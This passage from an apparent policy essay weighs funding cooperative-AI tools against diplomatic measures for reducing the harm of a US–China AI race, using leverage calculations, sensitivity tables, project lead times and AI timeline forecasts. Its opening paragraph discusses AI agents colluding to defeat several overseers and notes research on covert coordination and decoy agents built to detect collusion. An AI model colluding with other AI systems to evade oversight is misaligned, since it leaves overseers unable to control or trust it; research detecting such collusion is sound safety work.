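The possibility of collusion makes failure about 50 times as likely, and adding a fourth overseer would hardly help. Dafoe thinks cooperative AI is still worth pursuing because global coordination matters so much, but wants research on collusion to top the agenda. Some of this research has begun. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one new fellow will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build decoy agents that test whether others collude. Such research seems a better use of the next grant than work on making agents more cooperative in general.

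### A worked comparison

The leverage formula shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that a technical tool, such as a mediator that both governments trust, has a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time and, if it is ready, a 10 per cent chance of being adopted. If adopted, it would reduce the harm from the race by 30 per cent. For a diplomatic measure, such as a detailed procedure for handling AI incidents, suppose the corresponding figures are 60, 40 and 3 per cent.

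*Technical tool: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent*

*Diplomatic measure: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.72 per cent*

The difference is too small to mean anything. If the tool's chance of adoption were 12 per cent instead of 10, the two would be equal. The next table varies one input at a time within plausible ranges.

| Input | Low value | Leverage | High value | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: ready in time | 10% | 0.3% | 40% | 1.2% |
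| Tool: adoption | 2% | 0.12% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Tool: effect | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Measure: ready in time | 40% | 0.48% | 80% | 0.96% |
| Measure: adoption | 20% | 0.36% | 60% | 1.08% |
| Measure: effect | 0.5% | 0.12% | 6% | 1.44% |

The most uncertain estimate for the technical tool is its chance of adoption, which suggests that cooperative-AI researchers should ask officials what they would accept before spending years on a design. The size of the effect is the most uncertain estimate for the diplomatic measure, which supports Founders Pledge's preference for studying whether hotlines work.

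Some officials want technical help. DiNanno told the Senate that the State Department was trying to build an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in the very near term. Verifying that treaty is a different problem from monitoring AI, but a researcher who worked on it would learn what governments require.

The tool could also do harm. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it mainly strengthened threats and raised the cost of the race by 30 per cent, its average effect would fall to 18 per cent and its leverage to 0.36 per cent.

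Cost can change the ranking. If the tool cost $10 million and the diplomatic measure $2 million, the tool would yield 0.06 per cent per million dollars and the measure 0.36 per cent. But some technical projects are cheap, and if a small team could build the tool for $1 million, it would yield 0.6 per cent per million, more than the measure.

These figures are averages, but a donor needs to know what the next million dollars would change. Suppose it would raise either the tool's chance of being ready from 20 to 22 per cent or the measure's from 60 to 65 per cent. Each option would add 0.06 percentage points of leverage, so the donor could reasonably choose either.

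The two results add up to 1.32 per cent, but they can't be credited separately if governments would adopt the tool only after the diplomatic measure was in place. The measure has a 24 per cent chance of being both ready and adopted. In that case, a 10 per cent overall chance that governments adopt the tool would require a chance of about 42 per cent once the measure is in place.

| Work funded | Reduction in the cost of the race |
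|---|---|
| Tool only | 0 |
| Measure only | 0.72% |
| Both | 1.32% |

The whole 1.32 per cent would disappear without the diplomats, and 0.6 per cent would disappear without the engineers. Those losses add up to 1.92 per cent, more than the two groups achieve together, because the sum counts the tool's benefit twice.

Because of this dependence, diplomacy is more useful when engineers are also working on a tool. Raising the measure's chance of being ready from 60 to 70 per cent would then add 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.12 if there were no tool. A working instrument can sometimes make diplomats' work easier too. The joint nuclear tests of 1988, for example, removed a technical objection that had helped to delay a treaty.

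### Lead times and AI forecasts

The time that these projects take varies from months to decades.

| Project | Time taken |
|---|---|
| US–China AI channel | About four months from the leaders' instruction to the agreement |
| Joint nuclear tests | About a year from the specialists' meeting in Geneva to the explosions |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Five years from Schelling's proposal, but only ten months from the Cuban missile crisis |
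| Meters built into most AI chips | Five and a half to eight years, by the estimates Ansari cites |
| Limit on underground nuclear tests | 16 years from signature to ratification |
| Programs that cooperate with their own copies | More than 40 years since the first papers, with no known use between governments |

Cooperative-AI research is usually slow to have an effect. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) writes that the Cooperative AI Foundation's projects typically take years to produce measurable results. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until after 2030. Even a well-funded agency can fall behind schedule. ARIA planned to open a testing ground for agents in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, according to its *Scaling Trust*.

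Research can reach governments faster when officials are already writing rules. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined the consultation on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Later drafts included most of the additions it proposed on the risks from interacting agents. But adding a risk to a list is much easier than persuading a state to rely on a new device for its security.

If several current forecasts are right, there is little time for the slower projects. The Astralis Foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, with a serious possibility that it will come much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

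Others expect a longer wait, including the researcher Ege Erdil, who gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) offers some support for this view, reporting that two advanced models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Automating research also would not immediately give a state military dominance, so diplomats may have longer than the earliest dates suggest.

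Beliefs about how much time is left can reverse the comparison. Suppose the technical tool takes five years and has a 60 per cent chance of working, while the diplomatic measure takes one year and has a 67 per cent chance. If someone sees a one-in-three chance of having five years and a 90 per cent chance of having one, the tool has a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time and the measure 60 per cent, as in the original comparison. If they are instead 80 per cent confident of having five years and certain of having one, those chances rise to 48 and 67 per cent. The tool's leverage then rises to 1.44 per cent, and the measure's to only 0.8 per cent.

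A donor who is unsure about timing could support some of each. They should probably fund the quick projects first, because those are useful on either forecast and the donor can revise the rest of the plan as evidence arrives.

Rapid AI progress would also change which work needs people. If AI agents can soon design sensors and prove theorems about bargaining, a researcher who does the same work today may bring it forward by only a few months. AI is less likely to shorten the time that American and Chinese officials need to learn whom they can trust on the other side, so a person who can bring them together has a strong reason to start now.
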